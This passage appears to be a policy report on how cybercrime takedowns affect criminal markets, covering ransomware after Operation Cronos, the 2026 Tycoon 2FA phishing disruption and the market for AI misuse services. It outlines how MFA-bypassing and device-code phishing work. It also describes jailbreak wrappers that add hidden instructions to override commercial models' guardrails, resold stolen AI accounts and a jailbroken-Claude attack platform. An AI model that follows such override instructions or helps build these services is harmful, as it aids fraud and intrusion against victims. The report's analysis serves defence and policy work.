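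LockBit reopened its website within days of the takedown and claimed 154 new victims by mid-May, compared with 268 in the same period a year earlier. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* found that LockBit had already claimed at least 48 of the 154 before the takedown. Without those, the number of claimed victims was at least 60% lower than a year earlier.

The total number of ransomware attacks still rose, from 4,591 in 2023 to 5,289 in 2024, according to CTIIC's *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), a US intelligence report. The increase was 15%, down from 77% the year before. CTIIC credits police with the slowdown, but growth of 77% was unlikely to last. A senior official at Britain's National Crime Agency told Computer Weekly that other operations and greater awareness of ransomware had also helped. The attack counts depend partly on the gangs' own claims, and TechRepublic's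 *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024* notes that gangs sometimes repost old victims after a takedown to look active.

Ransom payments are probably the better measure of harm. The Record reported that they fell 35%, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $813 million in 2024. Dividing these totals by CTIIC's attack counts gives an average of about $272,000 per attack in 2023 and $154,000 in 2024. These averages are rough because the two datasets cover different events, but they suggest that attacks earned much less on average as they became more common.

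The whole drop is hard to attribute to Operation Cronos because of the timing. In the first half of 2024, which included the four months after the action, payments were on course for a record. Almost all of the fall came in the second half. Affiliates may have needed time to use up access they had already gained, or other causes may have mattered more. TechInformed reports that victims were increasingly refusing to pay. A few very large ransoms can also distort the total. One company paid $75 million in 2024, about 9% of that year's payments.

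### Which patterns recur?

In every case where both figures exist, the sellers that police targeted lost much more business than the market as a whole. These sellers could replace a domain or website within days but had much more trouble getting their customers back. Total activity recovered within a month in the drug markets and within about three to ten weeks among booters. Ransomware payments were still down at the end of the year, but nobody has separated the effect of the takedown from other causes.

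The structure of the market after a takedown is much harder to predict. Drug traders gathered on one market. Booter customers did something similar after the 2018 operation but not after the much larger one in 2022, and ransomware also became more fragmented after Operation Cronos. Booter customers don't need to use the same site as each other, so they have less reason than drug traders to gather on one surviving site.

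Which effects last depends partly on the type of takedown. A determined operator can replace seized domains with a few hours' work, and the second wave of takedowns against booters suggests that operators get better at this. When police secretly run a market, sellers can lose their reputations, even if total sales recover. Decryption keys obtained in a takedown can help victims even if every affiliate moves to another gang.

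The quick recoveries also make the long slump after Angler disappeared look unusual. Angler's customers had no equally good replacement, while booter customers could find an adequate one within weeks because the reflectors were still online for any seller to use.

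## What happened when the leading phishing service was disrupted in 2026?

On 4 March 2026 Europol announced that police and technology companies had disrupted Tycoon 2FA, the leading phishing-as-a-service platform. Such platforms rent out kits that imitate login pages and capture passwords or login sessions. Tycoon was back within days but had almost disappeared by July. However, it had been shrinking since the previous summer, and its customers had plenty of other services to choose from.

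### What Tycoon sold

Many accounts now require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, so a stolen password alone is often useless. Tycoon got around this by putting its own server between the victim and the real login page. When a victim typed a password into Tycoon's imitation of a Microsoft or Google page, the server passed it to the real site, which asked for the second proof. Tycoon showed the victim the same request and passed on the answer. The real site then issued a session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in, and Tycoon copied it. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) explains that the attacker could stay in the account after the victim changed the password, unless someone also ended the session.

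Prices started at $120 for ten days or $350 for a month. Customers got login-page templates, hosting and a control panel, but had to send the phishing emails themselves. Like Blackhole's renters, they relied on the seller for constant maintenance, since many of the web addresses lasted only one to three days.

Barracuda, an email security company, found that Tycoon accounted for 89% of the phishing-as-a-service activity it saw around April 2025 (*Tycoon 2FA didn't die*). Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* (2026) reports that Tycoon accounted for about 62% of all the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked in mid-2025, including more than 30 million emails in one month. The 62% must refer to a narrower category, because those figures imply a total of about 48 million emails a month, while Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first three months of 2026,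 or about 2.8 billion a month. Tycoon dominated the rental of kits that defeat multi-factor authentication, but even at its peak it probably accounted for about 1% of phishing emails.

Microsoft thinks Tycoon probably owed its popularity to earlier takedowns of two competitors, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. The dates only partly support this, because police did not act against RaccoonO365 until September 2025, when Tycoon was already well ahead.

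### The operation

Europol coordinated police from six countries, who worked with Microsoft and other companies to seize 330 domains that hosted Tycoon's control panels and phishing pages. Microsoft filed a civil suit in the United States together with Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share information about threats. Cloudflare, which had hosted most of Tycoon's pages, also took part.

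The authorities had not reported any arrests when the security firm CrowdStrike assessed the results in *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*. The operators therefore still had their code and customers, and were used to replacing domains. Shadowserver's list of domains Tycoon had used since 2023 contained 25,206 entries.

### Did Tycoon recover or collapse?

CrowdStrike found that Tycoon's activity fell to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then recovered completely. Barracuda found that attacks were down by 77% the following month, but that more than two million a month continued, according to ITPro's *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out*. Three other companies published figures. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), a quarterly report, tracks emails that lead to Tycoon's pages. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks*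 (2026) counts phishing attempts against organisations that use Okta to log in to Microsoft's services. SpyCloud's *The Most Active Phishing-as-a-Service Kits of 2026* counts stolen credentials SpyCloud has recovered from criminals.

| Source | What it counted | Before the takedown | After the takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Hijacked accounts it dealt with for clients | Early 2026 level | 25% of that level for two days, then back to it |
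| SpyCloud | Newly recovered stolen credentials | Not given | About 41% lower in the following week |
| Barracuda's figures in ITPro | Attacks detected | About 9 million a month (calculated) | Over 2 million a month, a 77% fall |
| Okta | Phishing attempts detected | 885 in the month before | 1,470 in the rest of March, 631 in April |
| Microsoft | Emails leading to Tycoon | 8.9 million in February | 7.6 million in March, 5.9 million in April (both calculated), 1.5 million in May, 1.2 million in June |

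Timing explains part of the disagreement. CrowdStrike's figures cover only March, when Microsoft's count was also just 15% lower than in February. Microsoft's count fell most steeply in May. But Barracuda had already reported its 77% drop by then, so timing can't explain all of the disagreement.

The companies also measured different stages of an attack. Barracuda and Microsoft count attempts, most of which fail, while CrowdStrike counts accounts that criminals got into. Attempts can fall more than successful attacks if the least competent customers are the ones who leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 careless customers send eight million emails and hijack 20 accounts, while 20 skilled customers send two million emails and hijack 80. If all the careless customers quit, emails fall by 80% but hijacked accounts fall by only 20%. This pattern would match the drug markets, where closures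 mostly drove away minor traders.

Some of the 77% may also be attacks that Barracuda no longer recognised as Tycoon's. Barracuda had identified much of Tycoon's activity by its hosting and domain names, which the operators changed after the takedown. Cisco had the same difficulty with Sweet Orange. Barracuda warned that the takedown's effect was largely limited to Tycoon's brand and visibility.

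CrowdStrike's evidence has its own weaknesses. The company handled at least 30 suspected Tycoon incidents between 4 and 6 March, and daily counts that small can change a lot by chance. It also inferred that the criminals had probably acquired, after the operation, eight internet addresses used for Tycoon's logins, because it first saw them on or after 1 March. But its list shows that it first saw five of them on 1 or 2 March, before the announcement.

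Even so, CrowdStrike was probably right that Tycoon was working again within days. Okta also detected more attempts in the weeks after the takedown than in the month before. Microsoft reported that people who clicked on Tycoon's links in March were much less likely to reach a working page, which suggests the initial disruption was bigger than the 15% fall in emails implies. By Microsoft's count, though, Tycoon was clearly much smaller by June, and CrowdStrike's March data is too early to contradict that.

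### Tycoon was already shrinking

Okta detected 11,199 Tycoon attempts in July 2025 and 885 in the month before the takedown. The takedown could not have caused this 92% fall.

Microsoft attributes a 92% decline in monthly email volume to the takedown, comparing June 2026 with the average for the second half of 2025, which was 15.1 million emails a month. But volume had already fallen to 8.9 million by February, so about 45% of the decline came before the operation. From February to June, volume fell 87%.

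An earlier takedown may also have reduced Tycoon's volume. In January 2026 Microsoft disrupted RedVDS, which rented out cheap virtual computers that many Tycoon customers used to send their emails (Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026)). Tycoon's volume fell by 54% that month, then rose by 44% in February. Microsoft says the holidays may also have played a part in the January fall. If the RedVDS takedown was the main cause, removing a supplier that Tycoon's customers shared did more immediate damage than seizing Tycoon's own domains.

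The largest fall came two months after the seizure, which is harder to explain. Tycoon left Cloudflare in late March and lost the protection that had made its pages hard for security companies to scan. Many of its new domains used Russia's .ru ending. Customers may have kept using a less reliable service until their subscriptions ran out, but nobody has published data on renewals.

### Where the customers went

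Barracuda saw more activity from two established kits, Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy, and from the newer Sneaky 2FA and Whisper 2FA. SecurityWeek's *Tycoon 2FA Loses Phishing Kit Crown Amid Surge in Attacks* reports that total attacks using Tycoon, Mamba 2FA, EvilProxy and Sneaky 2FA rose from roughly 20 million to over 23 million. Tycoon fell well behind Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy.

If these are monthly totals, attacks using Tycoon's three rivals grew by more than Tycoon's fell. The 77% fall that Barracuda reported implies that Tycoon accounted for about nine million of the four kits' 20 million attacks just before the takedown, or about 45%. Tycoon would therefore have lost about seven million attacks, while its rivals gained about ten million, rising from about 11 million to about 21 million. A year earlier Tycoon had 89% of a wider market, so by March 2026 police were removing a much weaker leader.

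Switching was easy because many customers already used several services. On 17 March, one campaign sent more than 1.5 million emails to over 179,000 organisations, probably using a single sending tool. Most links led to Tycoon's pages, but others led to Kratos (formerly Sneaky 2FA) and a newer service, EvilTokens.

Tycoon's methods also spread without its operators. Barracuda reported that rival kits had adopted tools Tycoon used and that some customers were running their own altered copies. It found motivational comments, which Tycoon used to pad its code, in a campaign that used a different phishing technique. Blackhole's leaked code was of little use by 2015 because its exploits were old. A copied phishing kit should stay useful for longer because the login page it imitates still exists, although security companies will learn to recognise the kit.

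The rise from 20 to 23 million attacks across four kits does not prove that the takedown increased harm. A 15% rise could easily have happened anyway, since some phishing was already growing quickly. Microsoft counted 59% more phishing emails with QR codes in February, before the takedown, and a further 55% more in March. Nobody seems to have published an interrupted time series for this takedown like those for booters.

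The total also leaves out every other kit. If Barracuda chose Tycoon's three rivals because they had grown, their combined total was bound to show growth, and it would miss any fall among smaller kits. The total also counts attempts rather than losses, and no company has published an estimate of how much money victims lost before and after the disruption.

Microsoft's counts of phishing by technique are a useful check because they still include customers who switch kits but keep the same technique. Many phishing pages use a CAPTCHA, a test meant to prove that the visitor is human, to keep out automated security scanners. Emails leading to such pages more than doubled in March, to 11.9 million, then fell to 2.2 million in June. Tycoon's share of these pages dropped from 41% to 12%. If its share of the emails was similar, Tycoon's total fell from about 4.9 million to 0.3 million and everyone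 else's from about 7.0 million to 1.9 million. The surge among Tycoon's rivals therefore didn't last, at least for this technique. By this estimate, slightly more than half of the decline occurred outside Tycoon, so its removal can't directly explain the whole fall, just as Angler's exit couldn't explain the whole 96% fall in exploit-kit traffic.

Some criminals turned to calls over Microsoft Teams, often posing as a company's IT support. By the end of June, weekly call attempts were nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. But they had risen by only about 80% since the start of 2026, so they must already have been more than five times that level in January. Most of the growth therefore came before the March takedown and cannot be displacement from it.

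### Did device-code phishing begin before the takedown?

Televisions, printers and other devices without a proper keyboard often display a short code that the owner enters on a phone or computer to approve the login. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a login and sends the code to the victim under some pretext. The victim enters it on Microsoft's real page, completes any multi-factor authentication and unknowingly gives the attacker access to the account.

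The technique uses no fake login page that the victim could spot, and it should work even against people who use passkeys, which defeat Tycoon's method. But an employer can block this type of login for nearly everyone, as the FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) recommends.

Device-code phishing was already spreading before March 2026. Microsoft (2025) called it "the next generation of credential theft" in its annual report. EvilTokens appeared in February 2026, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026), and a service called Kali365 was operating by 15 February. Criminals had good reason to adopt the technique whether or not Tycoon survived, because more organisations were introducing logins that resist the older method.

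The takedown may still have sped up the move to device-code phishing. Okta noticed that recent device-code campaigns used the same tricks as Tycoon campaigns to avoid analysis, and Proofpoint found a PDF in one of them that reused part of an old Tycoon link. SpyCloud found that Kali365's customers began by stealing session cookies, as Tycoon's did, but moved towards device codes during March. The timing fits displacement, but Kali365 was new and growing fast, so its customers might have changed methods that month anyway.

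The best-known growth figure comes from the security firm Huntress, which saw 1,380% more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). The figure doesn't settle what happened after the takedown, because about half of those four months came before it. The growth also started from a low base, since Microsoft said at the end of April that device-code phishing had not reached the scale of the other kinds of phishing it was tracking.

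### Kali365's false retirement

Kali365 cost $250 for 30 days. It grew from no customers to about 300 by the end of March and at least 500 by early May. On 21 May the FBI published a warning about it. The operators reposted the warning in their Telegram channel and, 13 seconds later, announced that they were closing immediately.

The service kept running under the name Green Octopus, which its operators had started using before the FBI's warning. SpyCloud continued to find newly captured logins every day, along with the same operators, customer accounts and payment wallets. The operators had moved the service to a new domain on 7 and 8 May and renamed the control panel on 14 May. The warning may have given them a convenient time to drop the old name, but it didn't cause the change.

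Customers could log in with their existing usernames and find the data they had stolen already transferred. This probably explains why Kali365 avoided the losses that booters suffered when they returned after police seizures. Booter customers had to find the replacement site and decide whether to trust it, whereas Kali365 moved its customers before anything was seized. After the move, cookie thefts fell by about 34%, while device-code thefts rose again to about half their March peak.

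SpyCloud also found that Kali365's customers used Tycoon, Kratos and other kits alongside it, choosing whichever suited the target. Some resold their access to a dozen or more customers of their own. Losing one kit is an inconvenience for people who already rent several, so a seller's retirement notice is little evidence that its customers have stopped phishing.

### The second half of 2026

In its next quarterly report, Microsoft counted about 21,000 emails leading to Tycoon in July, 99.8% fewer than in February. The number fell 98% between June and July alone, which is surprisingly sudden for a delayed effect of the domain seizures in March. The operators may have given up, or they may have changed the kit so much that Microsoft no longer recognised it. Microsoft has not explained the drop, and its chart of Tycoon's activity ends in July.

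New services kept appearing. The security firm ReliaQuest identified Jalisco and OmegaLord in July, and SpyCloud began seeing thefts by BlueKit in August. In June researchers got into the control panel of BigBear 2.0, which had stolen login details from 461 organisations (IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026)). The service had at least five customers and was still running when CloudSEK's *Tracking BigBear 2.0 Evilginx2 Phishing Campaign* described it.

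BigBear's operator had adapted Evilginx2, a free, open-source tool, and Kali365 used a customised version of it too. New sellers therefore don't have to develop the hardest part of the product or buy expensive exploits, which may be why Microsoft had found no single successor of comparable size by the end of June. EvilTokens came closest to becoming a new leader before Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September.

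The total volume of phishing did not stay low. The November edition of Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* reports nearly three billion phishing emails in September, 41% more than in August and slightly above January's 2.9 billion. QR-code phishing stayed well below its March peak, but phishing behind CAPTCHA pages had begun to recover. The overall total is a poor test of the takedown because Tycoon's 8.9 million emails in February were only about 0.3% of it, so even losing all of them would not have made a noticeable difference.

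## What do sellers of AI misuse offer, and could their customers do without them?

Free tools made phishing sellers easy to replace in 2026, and much of the trade in AI misuse is also easy to replace. Most sellers repackage models that other companies built. A customer who lost a seller could usually switch within days to a rival, a free jailbreak or an open-weight model. The best commercial models are harder to replace, but criminals can often access them without a specialist seller.

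### Four products

Many sellers offer access to a commercial model through a jailbreak. The customer types a request into the seller's website, which adds hidden instructions meant to override the model's guardrails and sends both to the model. Kriminal, a chatbot on the open web, works this way. It has a free version and four paid ones, from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. Its seller advertises help with writing exploits, tracing money and building false identities.

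ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that the Kriminal chatbot was a jailbreak built on another company's API, although its seller had told other criminals that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The website's code listed xAI's Grok as the main engine, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok when researchers asked it to drop its persona. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but Todd notes in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the code is the only evidence for Claude and doesn't show how the seller got access.

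Kriminal may not be doing much business, although ThreatDown calls it one of the most popular tools in the criminal AI market. It claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At the pay-as-you-go price of ten cents per message, those messages would have cost $1,840 in total, and a seller has no reason to understate its own figures.

Other sellers claim to run their own model with no guardrails to break. MessiahGPT gives visitors 50 free questions, then charges from $8 a month in cryptocurrency. Its seller claims to have trained it from scratch without safety training, and advertises complete ransomware, phishing kits and fraud guides. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) reports that the service was live but that outsiders could not verify the claims about the model.

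There is good reason to doubt sellers who claim to run their own models. Training a competitive model takes enormous computing power and expertise, and Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found no genuine home-grown criminal models at the end of 2025. One service they examined, Xanthorox, cost $300 a month and supposedly ran on its operator's own equipment, but the evidence strongly suggested that it was passing requests to commercial models such as Google's Gemini.

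Luciferus is another such service, sold by subscription on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos found it could generate malware. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* warns that a service without the usual guardrails makes it easier for people with little technical skill to get into cybercrime. But customers still have to get the malware past antivirus software and onto a victim's computer.

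Stolen accounts are the cheapest product. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that stolen ChatGPT accounts start at ten cents. Trellix found a dealer who bought stolen Claude logins in bulk for between 50 cents and $35, depending on the subscription type and remaining allowance. The dealer's customers presumably paid more. Another seller offered access to commercial models at 65% below the official price, with no filters beyond the models' own.

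Stolen accounts appeal to buyers because they are cheap and in someone else's name. They still have the developer's guardrails, so a buyer may also need a jailbreak. Buyers also risk getting nothing. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, describes a notable increase during 2026 in obvious scams, many of them fake offers of Claude access.

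The most ambitious sellers build a model into an attack tool. In March 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal who called himself Trim posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by 21 June he was advertising a platform that scans websites for weaknesses. The platform combined a jailbroken Claude, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 and 14 ordinary scanning programs. Trim claimed it could check a site and write a report in under ten minutes. He offered free access to the first 50 testers, but nobody appears to have published an independent test.

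A similar tool, APEX AI, supposedly turns the name of a company's website into a complete plan for a ransomware attack. Trellix could not verify that it does so reliably. A later version cost $100 a month, and its seller warned buyers that serious work still required skill. That warning is probably more accurate than the promise of a complete attack plan.

Trim built his platform with a Claude access key bought from a reseller for $4, and he went from tutorial to product in 12 weeks. At that cost, a new seller could replace him almost as quickly. Blackhole's successors needed a supply of exploits that could cost $100,000 or more, but Trim could rent the hardest part of his product, the AI model, from a company that had already paid to develop it.

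### Is there a leader?

No one appears to have published market shares for sellers of AI misuse. Ciancaglini and Sancho say the market had begun to consolidate around a few established sellers by the end of 2025, after a period when new brands appeared every week. They don't say how many customers each seller had. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes tools that criminals market as AI-enabled, but Sophos did not test whether they worked, so even a complete list of adverts would overstate the number of real products.

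The closest figure to a measure of the market's size is a count of posts that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon presented at a conference in June 2026. Her team analysed 4,000 entries from 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five criminal markets. Muncaster reports that posts mentioning AI tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February.

This 39-fold increase doesn't mean there were 39 times as many sellers, because one seller can post the same advert repeatedly, and many use automated Telegram accounts to find customers and take orders. The December figure also looks suspiciously low, because Ciancaglini and Sancho described a thriving market in 2025. Kaiser said that jailbroken and stolen services made up most of what was on offer, but that is the share of a type of product, so we can't tell from it whether one seller dominates.

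In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023 on nine criminal markets and forums, and identified 212 malicious applications built on AI models. Only 14 were commercial services and the other 198 were projects open to the public, although Hughes and colleagues describe all 212 as services. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, free alternatives therefore outnumbered paid services by 14 to one.

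The 212 applications relied on eight underlying models. Lin and colleagues also collected 182 jailbreak prompts, which worked on five commercial models, and found that OpenAI's models were the most common target. Because many sellers relied on the same few models, a seller's rivals could keep using its model if it disappeared, but a fix to one of the main models could affect many sellers at once.

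Price was a poor guide to quality. DarkGPT, which cost 78 cents for 50 messages, was among the best at producing malicious code that ran and escaped antivirus detection. BLACKHATGPT cost $199 a month, but the researchers paid for it and never received access. Customers who can't tell a good service from a fraud may prefer a familiar name, which could eventually help one seller attract more customers than the others.

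Entry prices seem to have fallen since 2023, when the services that charged by the month cost between about $65 and $199. MessiahGPT and Kriminal start at $8 and $12.99. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of jailbreak services could show how well guardrails are working, because effective guardrails should make jailbroken access scarce and expensive. By that test, guardrails have become less effective. But the cheapest plans allow few messages, and competition and the falling cost of running a model of a given quality may explain the lower prices just as well.

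### How WormGPT left and its name stayed

WormGPT was the first of these services to become famous. Unit 42 says it emerged in July 2023, although Ciancaglini and Sancho date its launch to March. It reportedly ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from 2021. Its creator claimed to have trained the model further on malware and other criminal material. Lin and colleagues list its price as €109 a month and estimate that it took in more than $28,000 in two months.

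If everyone paid the full price, WormGPT had about 120 paying customers a month. Blackhole's author reportedly had more than 1,000 and earned over three times as much as WormGPT did. Lin and colleagues paid for access to WormGPT that never arrived and found complaints from others who had the same problem, so some of its customers may have received nothing. WormGPT's revenue is therefore a better measure of curiosity about criminal AI than of crimes committed with it.

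The service closed by August 2023, after Krebs on Security had named its developer, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Hughes and colleagues quote what is probably its closing statement. They don't name the service and date the post to the second quarter of 2024, but the post mentions GPT-J 6B and may be a later copy. In it, the sellers complained about their portrayal in the media, called their product "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and said anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known jailbreak.

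The developers were probably right that their product was limited, since GPT-J 6B was much weaker than the model behind ChatGPT, although so much publicity also gave them an obvious reason to play it down. The closure resembles Nuclear's exit more than Blackhole's, because publicity seems to have driven the seller away without an arrest.

Customers had plenty of alternatives. Of the 14 commercial services that Lin and colleagues found, six launched in August 2023, when WormGPT was closing or had just closed. Sellers could hardly have developed all six in response to the closure, so WormGPT's fame probably attracted them to the market. Nobody tracked whether WormGPT's customers moved to these services, and forum users accused at least two of the six of being scams.

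Other sellers reused the WormGPT name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one service that ran on Grok and was advertised on a criminal forum in February 2025. Enterprise Security Tech describes another that used Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. One group using the name claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, but Ciancaglini and Sancho are suspicious of that figure. They also think it extremely unlikely that any of the newer services is really connected to the original.

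The replacements may well have been better than WormGPT, because they ran on newer and larger models. Losing its author ruined Blackhole, whereas little disappeared with WormGPT's developer except an outdated model and a website. WormGPT's successors could use its name to attract customers and get better technology from a commercial developer.

### Do these products help criminals?

Hughes and colleagues have the best evidence on whether customers benefit much from these products. From a collection of more than 100 million posts on criminal forums and chat channels, they selected 97,895 threads that started between November 2022 and December 2025 and contained AI-related terms. They later extended the sample to July 2026. Software sorted the threads by topic. Two researchers then closely analysed 3,203 threads from the original period, and one of them read over 20,000 more discussions.

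The researchers use "Dark AI" to mean models that sellers advertise as unrestricted or built for crime. Interest in these models has declined since early 2024. WormGPT was the best-known name, but it never appeared in more than about 25 threads at a time. Most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future. People who had tried the products often said they were not particularly useful, and the researchers found no significant evidence of novices using them successfully to learn hacking or build working tools.

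The topic counts are probably too low, because the software assigned no topic to 44% of threads in six forum sections devoted to AI. But the researchers reached the same conclusion by reading threads themselves, and a smaller study they cite, of 160 threads, also found very little successful use of custom-made criminal models.

Forum users increasingly discussed jailbreaking ordinary commercial models instead. This became harder after late 2024, when working methods were difficult to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week. Trim claimed that one of the methods he published in March 2026 worked 90% of the time, but that is little evidence that it still worked in June. A seller who keeps finding new jailbreaks therefore offers something useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails make large-scale misuse harder, even though determined users can get around them.

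In 2026, forum users began using Claude for programming on a large scale, much as legitimate developers did. They used it mostly for ordinary code, such as the software that runs an illegal business. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, while skilled users could do the same work faster. Many criminals had little need for AI because ready-made, well-tested attack software was already available.

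This data would miss some of the most successful criminals, who may work in private groups and have good reason to keep profitable methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough would still have led to tutorials and tools for sale on the forums, as earlier innovations did. Their argument is reasonable for widespread use by ordinary criminals, but it can't rule out serious use by a few skilled groups.

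Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including data thefts by people it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One intrusion took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. In another, criminals broke into a software company and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents, which can carry out many steps without further instruction, did nearly all of the work.

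The harm to these victims was plainly serious, although the report gives no total for the money they lost. Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers seems to contradict the forum study, which found that users still needed substantial expertise, but the examples don't quite support Anthropic's wording. One of the suspected ShinyHunters members made careless mistakes that exposed his own systems, but he was not a beginner. He ran ten cloud servers that searched 1.8 million mobile apps for passwords and access keys.

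The two accounts are mostly compatible if AI helps capable criminals much more than it helps novices. The sources also have opposite biases. Forum posts leave out people who keep quiet about their success, while Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse.

The criminals in these data thefts used Claude itself. In some cases they used access keys stolen from victims, one of which remained useful for about three weeks. They didn't need a service like Kriminal or MessiahGPT, so removing every such seller would not have stopped them. The AI-assisted phishing service EvilTokens is better evidence that paid services can cause harm, but it sold a complete method of attack.

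### What would customers use instead?

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes criminals on forums debating whether to use commercial models, jailbreak services or open-weight models run on their own equipment. The table lists the closest replacements for each product.

| If this seller disappeared | A customer could use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
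| Jailbreak wrapper | Another wrapper, a free jailbreak or an open-weight model | Jailbreaks often stop working within days |
| Hosted "uncensored" model | An altered open-weight model | Expensive hardware or weaker answers |
| Stolen account | Another stolen account or an ordinary subscription | A higher price or less anonymity |
| Attack tool | Free attack software combined with a capable model | More skill and time to set up |

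Jailbreak wrappers are the easiest to replace. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho described a free program that offered much the same functions as WormGPT by sending requests to commercial models. A customer who lost Kriminal could also switch to one of several similar services that charge about the same or less.

Customers of hosted models may not need a criminal seller. Abliteration, a company that shares its name with a technique for removing a model's refusals, openly sells what it calls "unrestricted AI". It launched a cheaper version in October 2026 (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*). People have lawful reasons to want such a model, including security research, so police can't treat every seller of unrestricted AI as criminal.

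The obvious substitute for a stolen account is another one. Developers can cancel a stolen key when they notice misuse, but Check Point Research found that criminals were collecting keys for several AI companies on a large scale, so the criminals can switch keys when one stops working. Without the 65% discount described above, a customer would pay nearly three times as much. That might deter a small operator who uses AI heavily, but it would hardly deter a gang demanding large ransoms.

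An attack tool saves its customers more work than a chatbot does. Anthropic notes that free software now reproduces much of the system that automated attackers use to direct a model through each stage of an intrusion. A skilled criminal could combine that software with a model and do without Trim. An unskilled one would find this harder, so removing a seller of attack tools should affect more customers than closing a chatbot.

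### How much worse are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the most important substitute because nobody can withdraw them. By late 2026 the best ones were only months behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers.

Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the best closed models (the figure is invented). A criminal who loses access to the best closed model can then switch to an open-weight model about as good as the closed models of six months earlier, and still do anything AI could help with at that time. Removing the seller prevents only the uses that became possible in the past six months, and only until open-weight models catch up.

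The gap matters even less when the seller offers an old model. Kriminal's code listed versions of Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, and its chatbot called itself Grok 4, which came out that July. Kriminal sold access in mid-2026, when both models were about a year old or more. If open-weight models were only some months behind, the best of them may have been better than the model Kriminal's customers were paying for.

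But many criminals can't run the best open-weight models themselves. The largest need expensive hardware, and the smaller ones that fit on an ordinary computer are slower and less capable. This is probably why forum users in Hughes and colleagues' research described the offline models they had tried as far worse than commercial ones. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no uncensored model available to download at the end of 2025 was as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* lists hardware limits and fraud by sellers as reasons criminals jailbreak legitimate models instead. Renting a server avoids the hardware problem, but it costs money and takes some skill.

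Criminals' choices suggest that open-weight models are not yet a perfect substitute. Dealers pay up to $35 for a stolen Claude login, which they would not do if their customers could get equally good help for free. Trim recommended GLM-5 and other Chinese models for requests that Claude refused, but he still used Claude for the most demanding work on his platform. Some of this preference may be due to convenience, and the rest is probably due to quality.

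However, serious attacks did not require the most powerful models. Anthropic found no hacking cases that involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The criminals used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, whose abilities open-weight models should match sooner. A skilled group that lost Claude would probably work more slowly for a while but could keep attacking.

People who can't find a jailbreak, set up a model or put together an attack tool themselves depend most on sellers. Judging by the forum evidence, they also achieve the least with what they buy. Removing a seller of jailbroken chatbots would therefore inconvenience many customers but probably prevent little harm. Removing a finished attack service could matter more, because such a service does the work that those customers can't.

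## What have the first legal actions against AI misuse services achieved?

Microsoft has brought two of the first legal actions against AI misuse services. The first, in December 2024, targeted Storm-2139, a network that sold access to AI through stolen accounts. Microsoft seized a website and named four alleged members but has not announced any arrests. The second, in September 2026, took down EvilTokens, a phishing service with built-in AI, and British police arrested two men accused of running it. Nobody appears to have measured whether either action reduced harm.

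### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 abused several AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that members got into customers' accounts with credentials they found exposed online and bypassed the services' guardrails. They then resold the access with instructions for making forbidden content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

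Microsoft divides the Storm-2139 network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made the images. These roles are similar to those around an exploit kit, but the most valuable part of Storm-2139's product, the AI models, belonged to Microsoft. The network also needed a supply of working credentials, and Microsoft could cancel any it knew were stolen.

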